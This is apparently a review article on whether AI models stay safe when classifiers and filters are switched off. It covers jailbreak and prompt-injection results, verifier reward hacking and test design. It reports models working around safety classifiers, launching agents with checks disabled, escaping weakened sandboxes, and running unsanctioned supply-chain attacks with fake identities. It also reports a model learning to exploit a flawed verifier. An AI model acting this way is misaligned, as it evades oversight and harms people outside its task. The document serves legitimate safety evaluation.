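In one attack that comes close to removing ReSA's check, the attacker's message included a fake safety check that had already approved the answer. The share of safe responses fell from 96.3% to 92.7% across four types of request, and from 89.8% to 78.3% for the hardest type. The models may still have run their own check, so this does not cleanly test how ReSA behaves without one.

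Training also allows better responses than a block. If someone hints at self-harm, a guard can only withhold the answer, while a trained model can offer support and suggest where to find help. Cao and colleagues included about 500 examples of such responses in the training data. On 153 self-harm requests, a judge model preferred the trained Llama model's response to the guarded one about 82% of the time. But training lowered the Llama model's average score on mathematics, coding and general knowledge from 61.9% to 59.8%, while adding the guard lowered it by only 0.3 points.

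### Training a model only to check

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification*, trained models to judge the safety of answers, then tested whether the models also gave safer answers. Their method, SInternal, has the model produce eight answers to each harmful request. If some are safe and some unsafe, it keeps one of each. Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model, then checks each answer against the safety rules and writes a critique followed by a verdict. The model learns to produce the critique and verdict from about 6,000 of these examples. It is never trained on answering or refusing requests.

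In the tests, the models received only the request, with no rules and no instruction to check anything. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded against a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Fortress is a set of jailbreaks from outside the training data, and STAR-1 is a more usual method that trains a model on safe reasoning and answers:

| | Plain harmful requests | WildJailbreak | Fortress |
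|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 41.2% | 44.4% | 52.6% |
| STAR-1 | 0.6% | 18.4% | 28.2% |
| SInternal | 0.6% | 6.8% | 19.2% |
| SInternal without the verdict | 7.3% | 7.6% | 18.8% |
| SInternal without the critique | 2.9% | 22.4% | 46.8% |

Learning to check made the model's own answers safer. The last two rows separate the effects of verdicts and critiques. A model trained only on verdicts learned to refuse most plain harmful requests but was almost as vulnerable to Fortress as the base model. A model trained only on critiques resisted jailbreaks about as well as the full version, though it answered more of the plain harmful requests. The protection against new jailbreaks seems to come from the explanations of why an answer is harmful.

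Claude wrote those explanations, so the model may have benefited from imitating a stronger model's reasoning about harm in general rather than from learning to verify. The ablation doesn't separate the two.

SInternal didn't make this model refuse more harmless requests. The model answered 95.6% of the XSTest questions before training and 98.0% after. The 8-billion-parameter model answered fewer after training, falling from 96.0% to 92.0%. One attack designed for reasoning models still succeeded 90% of the time against the 14-billion-parameter model, and 62% of the time after further reinforcement learning.

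Zhang and colleagues also measured how well models judge answers when they have the rules in front of them. The scores are F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of real cases that the model finds:

| Model size | Random guessing | Base model | STAR-1 | SInternal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 62.4 | 48.4 | 32.2 | 85.9 |
| 8 billion | 63.8 | 71.6 | 59.3 | 89.0 |
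| 14 billion | 60.4 | 71.1 | 53.9 | 89.3 |

The untrained models were poor judges even when given the rules, and the smallest did worse than guessing. This result supports ReSA's claim better than ReSA's own experiments with prompts do, because it suggests that a small untrained model told to check its answers would often misjudge them. The models in this test had little safety training, so a stronger model might judge well without any extra training. Training on safe answers, as STAR-1 does, made all three models worse at judging. A developer who wants a model to check its own answers therefore can't assume that one that refuses harmful requests reliably will also be a good judge.

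SInternal seems to make responses safer even when the model doesn't write a visible safety check. On a set of jailbreaks, GPT-4o found a check in the written reasoning of 50.4% of the trained model's responses, compared with 16.0% of the base model's. Almost every response with a check was safe. We calculate from the published figures that about 58% of the trained model's responses without a check were also safe, compared with 17% of the base model's. The two models didn't omit the check on the same set of requests, but the difference is large enough to suggest that training also changed how the model answers without one.

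### Leaving out the written reasoning

If a model can be safe without writing a check, a developer could try to do without the check. *More Thinking, Less Talking* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) treats written safety reasoning as a weakness because it can reveal harmful information and shows attackers how the model decides. Its method, HIAR, trains the model to reach the same decision without writing any safety reasoning.

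They argue that the reasoning's effect on an answer is close to that of a small change in the network's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. The change is a low-rank update. If W is a layer's matrix of parameters, the new matrix is

W′ = W + BA

where B and A are two much narrower matrices. For a square layer with 4,096 rows and a rank of 16, B and A together hold about 131,000 numbers, while W holds 16.8 million. The update is therefore cheap to train, but it can change the layer only in a limited number of directions.

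The paper reports that attacks succeeded 43% less often than they did against strong alternatives. That could be a fall from 50% to 28.5% or from 5% to 2.9%, so the figure doesn't show whether the model is safe enough to use. The most useful way to find out what remains when the written safety reasoning is removed would be to test the same model with and without it on the same attacks.

### More reasoning at inference, with no training

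Training is a poor fit when customers need different rules, as a children's storytelling app and a coding assistant do. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces SpecBench, a benchmark for this situation. It has 1,500 prompts in five settings, each with about ten safety rules and ten helpfulness rules. Every model gets the rules in its prompt.

A response that breaks any safety rule scores zero. Otherwise it scores

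α + (1 − α) · r

where r is the share of the relevant helpfulness rules it follows and α is 0.3. A safe refusal that helps nobody therefore still scores 0.3.

Their method, Align3, steers a reasoning model through three steps in one response. The model first thinks about the helpfulness rules. Near the end of its reasoning, it receives the safety rules and revises its plan, and before answering it goes through all the rules once more. The table shows results for Qwen3-14B:

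| | No safety rule broken | Helpfulness rules followed | Score | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 64.3% | 70.6% | 51.0 | 946 |
| Best of 15 responses | 64.2% | 75.3% | 53.2 | 14,231 |
| Repeated revision with a reward model | 68.5% | 78.3% | 58.8 | 21,583 |
| Ordinary reasoning | 70.0% | 73.8% | 57.3 | 1,550 |
| Align3 | 76.4% | 74.8% | 62.9 | 1,832 |

The paper reports a gain of 11.9 points for Align3, but 6.3 of these came from switching on ordinary reasoning. Align3 added the other 5.6 with only 18% more tokens. Picking the best of 15 responses used far more tokens and did not improve safety, probably because the reward model that selected the response gave more weight to content than to the safety rules.

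*Safety Context Injection* (Xu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for protecting models that a developer can use but not retrain. A second model reads each request first and either blocks it or adds a written report on the risks, which the protected model reads before the request. A fast version produces the report in one pass, while a slower version uses an agent to collect evidence from long or heavily disguised requests.

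The report is meant to help with models that show caution in their reasoning and then give a harmful answer anyway. Wang and colleagues' model did the reverse when it decided to write a fantasy scene and then refused. Xu and colleagues state that both versions reduced successful attacks and toxic output against five types of jailbreak. They list token use among their measures, but not over-refusal. That omission matters because DeepSeek-V3 refused more requests under a safety prompt, and a report that makes every unusual request sound dangerous would also lower the success rate of attacks.

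### Do the two sides compare like with like?

Only Wang and colleagues tested the same model with written rules in the prompt but no training, and with training but no written rules. The prompt did better on familiar jailbreaks, mainly because it caused less over-refusal. ReSA and its guard also shared a base model, but a guard works differently from a written policy.

SpecBench allows one more comparison. It includes two models trained for safety, RealSafe-R1 and STAIR, that build on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model as two of the models tested with extra reasoning. All six rows below had the rules in the prompt:

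| | No safety rule broken | Helpfulness rules followed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 56.9% | 66.0% | 44.5 |
| The same, with repeated revision | 57.3% | 72.1% | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 53.7% | 45.4% | 35.0 |
| The same, with Align3 | 58.7% | 57.0% | 42.8 |
| RealSafe-R1-8B | 83.6% | 37.4% | 45.9 |
| STAIR-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.3% | 36.9% | 48.3 |

The safety-trained models broke safety rules much less often, although nobody had trained them on SpecBench's rules. They were also far less helpful, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to frequent refusals. STAIR and repeated revision nearly tie on the combined score, but the result depends on α, the credit given to a safe but unhelpful answer. Recalculating the score with α at 0.5 puts STAIR ahead by 60 to 51, while α at 0.1 puts it behind by 37 to 45. For models of this size, extra thinking made answers more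 helpful but did little for safety.

The attacks were less evenly matched. SpecBench uses the same disguised requests for every model. Some of the attacks on ReSA adapt to their target, which the paper describes as the model itself. The guarded system may therefore have faced attacks designed for the model without its guard, which would have made the guard's test easier than ReSA's.

Neither approach consistently uses less compute. Repeated revision multiplied the Llama model's output by 21, while Align3 increased DeepSeek-R1-Distill's by only 4%. ReSA made Qwen's mathematics answers 66% longer and also required one-off training. A written guideline adds nothing to the output, but the model has to process it with every request.

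None of these experiments tests all four conditions in the comparison. SpecBench always supplies the rules, SInternal's answers were generated without them, and neither Wang and colleagues nor Cao and colleagues report results for a trained model with the guideline or the guard added back. GPT-5-chat, which had both safety training and the rules in its prompt, scored highest on SpecBench, at 82.1. It broke no safety rule in 93.7% of its responses and followed 82.5% of the helpfulness rules. Zhang and colleagues credit much of this to OpenAI's training method, which rewards safe partial help instead of flat refusal. But GPT-5-chat is also a much stronger model than the others, and there is no version without the safety training to compare it with.

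## Deployed models tested with and without their safeguards

People who use a commercial model usually see only the combined result of its training and the checks around it. Suppose the bank rents the model behind its assistant from a provider. The provider has trained the model to refuse harmful requests and ignore planted instructions. On its own servers, it also runs classifiers, which judge text or actions instead of producing them. One classifier can scan the customer's message and the attached letter before the model reads them, and another can check an answer or block an action before it takes effect. The bank can also add its own gate.

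### The same weights with different filters

Anthropic releases one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have identical trained weights according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block risky requests in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of these for vetted users. During training, Anthropic also produces a "helpful-only" version without any safeguards, and it lets outside evaluators test the version with harmlessness training, the version without it, or both. A provider with these versions has most of what a four-cell comparison needs, since the helpful-only version could stand in for the base model and the safeguard classifiers could run on either version.

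When Fable 5.2 blocks a request, an older model responds instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). In early testing, Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1. This drop doesn't show that the model itself complies more, because a provider can also reduce blocks by making its classifiers less sensitive to harmless requests, as Anthropic did between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

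### Prompt injection with safeguards on and off

Providers often test the model by itself. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI runs its main safety benchmarks without system-level safeguards to make sure the underlying behaviour is good enough. Its jailbreak tests also leave out the production classifiers, so they measure only one layer of protection.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports tests of the model as a coding and computer-use agent without the extra production safeguards. The model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison and helped the most with legitimate security work. Results for one layer can be hard to interpret, because how much the lower refusal rate helps an attacker depends on the classifiers that the tests left out.

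For prompt injection, Anthropic has published results both ways. The table shows how often attacks succeeded:

| Model and task | Attempts allowed | Safeguards off | Safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, browser | 100 per environment | 13.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, browser | 100 per environment | 12.0% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, browser | 100 per environment | 8.0% | 1.4% |
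| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical computer use | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, browser | not stated (129 scenarios) | 3.7% | 0% |

The figures for the 4.5 models come from Anthropic. VentureBeat reports those for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* takes the Opus 5 results from Anthropic's *System Card* for that model, published in July 2026.

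The rates for the 4.5 models and Opus 4.6 measure different things. For the 4.5 models, they are the share of individual attacks that succeeded. At 1.4%, an attacker who made 100 attempts would still succeed 1.4 times on average, although the successes may cluster in a few environments. For Opus 4.6, they are how often an attacker had succeeded at least once by the 200th attempt.

A single attempt against Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, eight attempts would reach 78.6%, and 200 would almost certainly succeed. Some situations must therefore have been much harder to attack than others. The same effect makes resampling less useful than a model's average success rate suggests, but here it helps the defender.

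The task affected attack success more than the safeguards did. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 failed even without safeguards, so a filter could not lower the success rate. On graphical tasks, more than half of the attacks succeeded even with the filter.

The quality of the filter also mattered. On the same model, Opus 4.5, Anthropic's older browser safeguards lowered the attack success rate only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while the improved ones lowered it to 1.4%.

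Attacks on Opus 5 failed in all 129 scenarios only when it ran with Auto Mode, a feature of products such as Claude Cowork. Auto Mode scans incoming data for hidden instructions before the model processes them and separately blocks dangerous actions, so an attacker has to get past both safeguards. Even if about 2% of similar scenarios were vulnerable, seeing no successful attacks in 129 would not be surprising. Attacks on the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded 0.93% of the time, less often than attacks on Opus 5 without Auto Mode.

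A company that builds a product on such a model may not have the same protection. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of malicious coding requests, and that most of the agent tests left out additional production safeguards. Anthropic advises developers who access the model directly to add their own safeguards.

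None of these pairs includes a base model, so we can't calculate a retained share. They show what the safeguards add to a trained model, but not what training had already achieved.

The security company Gray Swan tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 1,810 prompt-injection attacks. With safeguards on, the estimated success rate within 15 attempts was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gives no matching figure for Astra with safeguards off, so the improvement could come from training, from the safeguards or from both.

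OpenAI did publish a paired test of an instruction in the prompt. Agents worked in realistic workplace applications where ambiguous requests and complicated permissions made mistakes likely. A confirmation policy told them when to stop and ask the user, for example before making a purchase. The table shows how often something went wrong, such as an unauthorised transaction or a data leak:

| | Without the policy | With the policy |
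|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The policy more than halved Sol's failures but barely changed Astra's. If Sol were the base model and the policy a filter, the share of the improvement that remains without the policy would be (18.8 − 3.4) / (18.8 − 3.0), or about 97%. Both assumptions are only approximately true, because Sol had its own safety training and differs from Astra in other ways, and a written policy can't block an action. OpenAI trained Astra to be careful with consequential actions, and this training seems to work without the policy. Some of the improvement could come from agents avoiding tasks, since the table doesn't show how many they completed.

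### When the model can work around the check

Unlike a robot's policy, which can only propose movements to its filter, a coding agent can run commands, start other agents and change settings, so it may be able to get around its filter. Anthropic's internal monitoring found Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases it launched other agents with their permission checks disabled, so those agents ran without that safeguard, as in a filter-off test. This behaviour occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and Anthropic concludes that the model was trying to finish the user's task.

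OpenAI tested whether models try to get around refusals by Auto-review, in which a second model judges whether an agent may run a command outside its sandbox (a restricted environment). Each test began just after Auto-review had refused a command. Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying something very similar. In 0.3% of runs, it exploited a badly configured part of Auto-review. Astra never tried either. OpenAI built this test after Astra's training had finished, so Astra could not have trained on it.

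Astra did less well when the obstacle came from the environment, such as an "access denied" error. It looked for a way around it in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol. OpenAI notes that the situations were mostly low-stakes and that its other safeguards would probably have stopped many of the attempts.

Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox and gave models more than 1,800 tasks, most of which they could solve only by escaping it. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of the tasks, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. These improvements matter even to a provider that always keeps its safeguards on, because safeguards don't work if the model can get past them.

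### GPT-6 Astra with its cyber classifiers off

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, with the classifiers meant to block supply-chain attacks switched off. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people depend on. AISI published the test on 28 September 2026 as *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports the results. The test ran in a simulation, so no real system was at risk.

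When assigned a security test, Astra completed an attack on software outside the test's scope in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. Astra's methods included inventing identities to deceive developers and posting comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target.

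Astra often asked for permission first, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. It received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

The 29.2% is the trained model's violation rate with the classifiers off. It isn't an estimate of how often customers' agents launch attacks, because OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour and the simulation gave the model an opportunity to attack. The reported results don't include a rate with the classifiers on. That rate might be close to zero, but we shouldn't assume so, since AISI warns that sandboxing and monitoring may also be necessary and that they could become less reliable as models improve.

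Completing an attack also takes skill. GPT-5.5 might have scored zero partly because it failed at attacks it had started, so the models may not differ in willingness alone. AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation, because a model that notices it is in a simulation may act differently from one that believes the targets are real.

The two newer models had ranked in the opposite order in OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI gave them some of the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, and surrounded each problem with infrastructure containing a planted service that offered a tempting shortcut. Without cyber safeguards, Sol attacked the service in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI warned that tests with two planted services provide limited evidence about other situations. AISI's results support that warning, showing that a low attack rate without safeguards applies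 only to the kinds of temptation tested.

Some tests with safeguards disabled measure only what a model can do. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes one in which AISI asked models to take over a simulated company network. With their safeguards disabled, GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run, and a typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. Because AISI told the models to attack, the test doesn't measure whether they stay within their instructions, but it does show how much could depend on the safeguards.

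Switching filters off can also be dangerous for the tester. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how agents in a routine cyber evaluation took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI had given them access to the open internet and disabled some of their safety filters.

### Training a model for the filter that will judge it

A provider that will always run a classifier could train its model to work well with that classifier instead of training it to be safe on its own. The preprint *Don't Walk the Line* (Ball and Haupt, 2025) proposes a method for this called Boundary Guidance.

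Their argument starts with the classifier's mistakes. Let t be the probability, according to the classifier, that an output is unsafe. The filter blocks the output if t reaches a threshold. If we assume these probabilities are accurate, the expected value of an output is

−(1 − t)λ if the filter blocks it

u − t if the user sees it

Here u is how useful the output is, λ is the cost of withholding a safe answer, and showing an unsafe answer costs 1. Suppose u and λ are both 1 and the threshold is 0.5. An output with t = 0.05 is worth 0.95, and one with t = 0.45 is worth 0.55. Just above the threshold, at t = 0.55, the value drops to −0.45, because the withheld answer has a 45% chance of being harmless. At t = 0.95 the value rises to −0.05, because the withheld answer is almost certainly unsafe.

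Ordinary safety training rewards the model for lowering t, the classifier's estimated probability that an output is unsafe. It would therefore reward moving an output from 0.95 to 0.55, even though this makes the whole system worse. Boundary Guidance instead uses reinforcement learning to reward outputs that the classifier can confidently judge as either safe or unsafe, and adds a reward for usefulness.

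Ball and Haupt trained four models with Llama Guard 2 as the classifier. They compared each with its original version on new prompts of the same kinds, always with a filter on. GPT-4.1 rated helpfulness from 1 to 4 and harmfulness from 0 to 3:

| | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Helpfulness** | | | | |
| Original model | 2.13 | 2.72 | 2.63 | 2.77 |
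| Boundary Guidance | 2.26 | 2.75 | 2.66 | 2.71 |
| Classifier signal only | 1.40 | 2.75 | 2.67 | 2.80 |
| **Harmfulness** | | | | |
| Original model | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Boundary Guidance | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Classifier signal only | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Harmfulness fell in every case. The usefulness reward made little difference to the three larger models, but without it the smallest one learned to refuse almost everything.

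The printed reward formula doesn't quite match the paper's argument. The reward is u + t when t is at least 0.5 and u − t otherwise, so an output with t = 0.95 earns a full point more than an equally useful one with t = 0.05. The version that uses only the classifier signal scores those two outputs equally, which makes it a better test of the idea, and it did about as well on the larger models.

The experiments don't show that avoiding the boundary is better than ordinary safety training. Ball and Haupt compared their method with untrained originals and two variants, but not with a model trained simply to lower t, which might also have become less harmful.

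The Boundary Guidance paper also reports no results with the filter off, and its training objective gives little reason to expect good ones. The objective can reward an obviously harmful answer because the filter will stop it, whereas a model trained to work alone has to avoid such answers. Like the robot policies in the theorem on permanent filters, the model needs its filter to stay in place. A provider that replaced the filter might also have to retrain the model, since the new filter would have a different boundary.

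One variant went further and rewarded the model during training for giving clearly unsafe answers to prompts the classifier judged unsafe, because such answers are easier to catch. Even with the filter on, harmfulness rose in three of the four models and stayed the same in the smallest, while helpfulness fell in all four. For the 14-billion-parameter model, blocked responses rose from 33 to 305 out of 1,000 test prompts. Among the harmful answers that got past the filter, one opened with an apology, and another gave tips for cheating in an exam while warning that cheating is wrong.

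### Weights outside the provider's control

All the classifiers described here are separate programs that run on the provider's servers, so a copy of the model's weights doesn't include them. Someone who stole the weights of Fable 5.1 would also have those of Mythos 5.1, because the two files differ only in name. OpenAI encrypts its stored versions of Astra and restricts access to them, which helps prevent anyone from running the model without its classifiers.

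A developer that publishes its model's weights deliberately gives up control over whether the model runs behind a filter. A responsible company can still add its own filter, but nobody can make an attacker do so. The weights include the trained behaviour but not the filter, so the result with the filter off is the relevant one for an open model.

Further training can also change trained behaviour, as it did in Ball and Haupt's failed variant. The original models were ordinary chat models that already refused many harmful requests. After one pass through 7,880 prompts, which adjusted about 1% as many parameters as full training would, they answered more of those requests. This shows that trained refusals can weaken quickly under a different objective, but it doesn't measure how well they resist a deliberate attempt to remove them, because the training was meant to help a safety filter.

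Even additional safety training can weaken a model's existing protection. Preference training undid most of the protection that one of Wang and colleagues' fine-tuned models had gained against an adaptive jailbreak.

Providers also see regressions between versions. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's statement that it adjusted both models' refusal boundaries after their resistance to jailbreaks had declined. OpenAI could make that correction before release and can keep changing its classifiers afterwards. A developer that finds a similar weakness in published weights can release a better version but can't change copies already downloaded.

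## How to test a trained model with the filter switched off

Published tests of deployed models rarely fill more than two of the four cells, and readers often can't tell which safeguards were running. A developer who controls the model can run the full comparison. Suppose the bank has trained its assistant on verdicts from the same verifier that runs its gate, and wants to know whether the assistant has learned to pay only recipients the customer has named. Each step of the test rules out a different way a good score could be misleading.

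### Write down the rule and measure violations separately

Before training, the bank writes down the rule and decides what counts as breaking it. For each test task, a person could list the recipients the customer has authorised. After the run, ordinary code compares that list with the payments in the simulated accounts. Because this measure doesn't depend on how the gate interprets the conversation, it can expose a model that has learned the verifier's mistakes instead of the rule. Yu's violation rates come from the training gate, so they may miss such a model.

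A second measure can also have gaps. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) cites a report that one benchmark's check for deleting a record would also accept the deletion of unrelated records. The bank's code should therefore look for every payment that should not have happened, as well as the one that should. Asking a language model to judge the transcripts may not be enough. In a test the same paper describes, the judge that was best at spotting harmful side effects identified the type of mistake in only 24.1% of the 232 runs that had them. People should also read some of the transcripts that the automatic measures approve.

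### What a model learns from a faulty verifier

Random errors in a verifier mostly slow training down. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) models a verifier that accepts a compliant output with probability s and a violation with probability f, regardless of what else the output contains. In this model, the errors scale the training signal by s − f. With s = 0.95 and f = 0.05, the signal keeps its direction and 90% of its strength. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses estimated error rates to correct training for this kind of noise.

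Systematic errors are more dangerous, because a model can learn to exploit them. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, a preprint, work out when this happens in reinforcement learning. Let p be the share of responses that the verifier accepts, and q the share of accepted responses that are wrong. If the verifier never rejects a correct response, the share of correct responses is p(1 − q). The reward depends only on p. Suppose training raises p from 0.6 to 0.7 while q rises from 0.3 to 0.5. The reward goes up, but correct responses fall from 42% to 35%. In general, correctness falls whenever

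p × (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of change of p)

Moya and colleagues identify two mechanisms that can drive q up. Accepted errors contribute to the reward signal in proportion to their share, so the more common they are, the more training reinforces them. In the simplest case, a model has three possible responses, each with its own adjustable score: a correct one with probability G, an accepted error with probability H, and a rejected one. Training then changes log(H/G) at a rate of

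(1 − p)(H − G)

If an accepted error starts out more likely than the correct response, training widens the gap. In a real network, responses share parameters, so a change that makes correct responses more likely than rejected ones may also make accepted errors more likely. This may widen the gap further or counteract the widening, depending on whether the change raises the probability of accepted errors more or less than that of correct responses.

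The developer can't count on noticing this from the training records. Imagine two tasks with the same verifier. In one, every accepted response is correct, and in the other, some are wrong. The verifier gives the same verdicts in both, so the model receives the same rewards and updates. A monitor that has only these records can't distinguish the two tasks. Moya and colleagues prove that no method limited to such records is guaranteed to reduce accepted errors without also reducing correct responses. Knowledge of the task, or separate checks of correctness, can reveal the difference.

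They tested this on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a table, giving a 12-digit answer. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Every prompt also contained a hint with the right last pair and at least one mistake in the first ten digits, so copying the hint earned the reward. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and answers that the verifier would reject. The table shows averages over five training runs on test prompts:

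| | Accepted by the verifier | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| After reinforcement learning | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| With every accepted response audited | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| With a quarter of accepted responses audited | 99.5% | 95.2% |

Violations detected by the training verifier fell from 30.5% to 0.6%, but wrong answers overall rose from 69.5% to 97.8%. A filter-off test scored with the same verifier would have shown near-perfect compliance.

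The last two rows use a correction based on audits, which reveal whether an accepted response is really correct. From the audited responses, the method estimates the direction g_H in which the model's parameters would have to change to make accepted errors more likely. It also estimates the direction g_A that raises acceptance overall. It then removes from g_H the part that lies along g_A:

v = g_H − (g_H · g_A / ‖g_A‖²) · g_A

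Each update subtracts a multiple of v. To a first approximation, this does not change the acceptance rate, so any fall in accepted errors must come with an equal rise in correct responses. Auditing a quarter of accepted responses required only 72 audits per run on average. Subtracting g_H itself worked about as well by the end of training, but subtracting v, the adjusted version, reached high accuracy sooner.

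The experiment made cheating unusually easy, since the model had practised copying hints and every prompt contained one. The audit results were also always correct. The guarantee for the correction assumes exact updates and audits that cover all accepted errors. A bank shouldn't expect the same figures, but it could use the method by having people check a random sample of the payments that its verifier approves during training.

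### Remove every aid

For the filter-off cells, the bank has to switch off more than the gate. The software around the assistant may retry failed calls, pick the best of several answers or mask the recipient field, and the system prompt or tool descriptions may repeat the rule. If any of these stays on, the bank could credit the model with compliance that comes from the surrounding setup. Suppose the assistant attempts a forbidden payment 40% of the time, and hidden software discards the first two bad attempts but releases the third regardless. If the attempts are independent, the measured rate of forbidden payments would be 0.4³, or 6.4%.

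The bank can check whether any filters are still running by sending a known forbidden payment through the test system and confirming that it reaches the simulated account. It can also compare the number of outputs the model generated with the number the software released. The test must run in a sandbox, since nothing else will stop a bad payment. If the bank rents its model and can't switch off the provider's classifiers, the test measures the model and classifiers together.

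The bank should remove instructions about the rule from the prompt but keep information the assistant needs for the task, such as the customer's messages, which name the permitted recipients. If the deployed assistant will have the rule in its prompt, the bank can run an extra test with the rule restored. Only the test without the rule shows what the model has internalised.

### Run all four cells on the same new tasks

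To rule out memorisation, the bank should keep some customer requests and all their variants out of training, because a reworded training task is not new. It should also hold back some of the attackers' goals, which Yu did not do.

Every cell should use the same tasks, and the bank should check what happens when a run fails for technical reasons. Yu excluded runs that exceeded the model's length limit, and the excluded runs differed between versions. In one training run, 9.2% of the trained model's 250 completed trajectories contained a violation, compared with 6.1% among the 230 cases that every version completed. By our calculation, about 9 of the other 20 trajectories contained violations. Reporting both rates shows how much the exclusions matter.

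The sampling settings should match those in deployment. Yu tested at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable next token. This makes results easier to repeat but can hide violations. An assistant that starts a forbidden payment 30% of the time at its deployment settings might never do so at temperature 0, because another action is more probable.

### Count permitted payments and interventions

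To detect avoidance, the bank records how often the assistant completes its tasks and how often it makes payments that the rule permits. It should keep separate counts for each guarded tool, because overall figures can hide avoidance of a single tool, as they did with calendar events in Yu's experiment.

In the filter-on cells, the bank also records the intervention rate. It should measure this rate in separate runs with the filter on rather than estimate it from the filter-off transcripts.

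### Change one thing at a time

An assistant that passes on new tasks may still have learned a superficial cue, such as a phrase that appears in every planted instruction. The bank can check for this by changing one feature of the test at a time, so that it can tell which change caused any new failures. It can first reword the attacks, then move the planted text from a letter to an email, or add a tool for scheduled payments that the assistant has never seen.

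Changing the rule is a separate test. If the bank begins to allow payments to anyone in the account history, an assistant that has learned the old rule may keep refusing them. Those refusals would be evidence that training worked, but they would also suggest that the bank will have to retrain the assistant or override its habit whenever the policy changes.

### How many tasks the test needs

If the assistant made a forbidden payment in 1% of tasks, the chance of seeing none in n independent tasks would be 0.99ⁿ. This chance first drops below 5% at n = 299, so the bank needs 299 tasks without a forbidden payment to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. If the bank sees one forbidden payment, it needs 473 tasks in total to reach the same conclusion. If it sees none in 100 tasks, it can conclude only that the rate is below about 3%.

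These figures assume that each task provides independent evidence. Agent tests often combine a few user requests with many attacks, and an assistant that resists one attack on a request is likely to resist others. If each request appears in m trajectories, the effective sample size is roughly

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where N is the total number of trajectories and ρ is the correlation between results on the same request. At ρ = 0, the results are independent, and at ρ = 1 every attack on a request ends the same way. Yu's test had about 240 trajectories from 23 user tasks, so m is about 10.4. If we assume that ρ is 0.3, the effective sample size is

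240 / (1 + 9.4 × 0.3) ≈ 63

With no violations, 240 independent trajectories would give an upper bound of 1.2% on the violation rate, but an effective sample of 63 gives a bound of only 4.6%. Adding attacks to the same 23 tasks would help little, because even an unlimited number would give an effective sample of at most 23/0.3, or about 77. Reaching an effective sample of 299 with the same number of attacks per task would take about 110 tasks.

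With a cluster bootstrap, the developer doesn't have to assume a correlation, which is rarely known in advance. The developer draws tasks at random with replacement, keeps all the trajectories of each drawn task together, and recalculates the result. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives a confidence interval. On the 230 cases that every version completed, Yu's trained model had about 33 percentage points fewer violating trajectories than the base model. Treating the cases as independent would give a margin of about 7 points either way. The cluster bootstrap gave an interval from 17 to 50 points, more than twice as wide, so the improvement is still clear but its size is much less certain.

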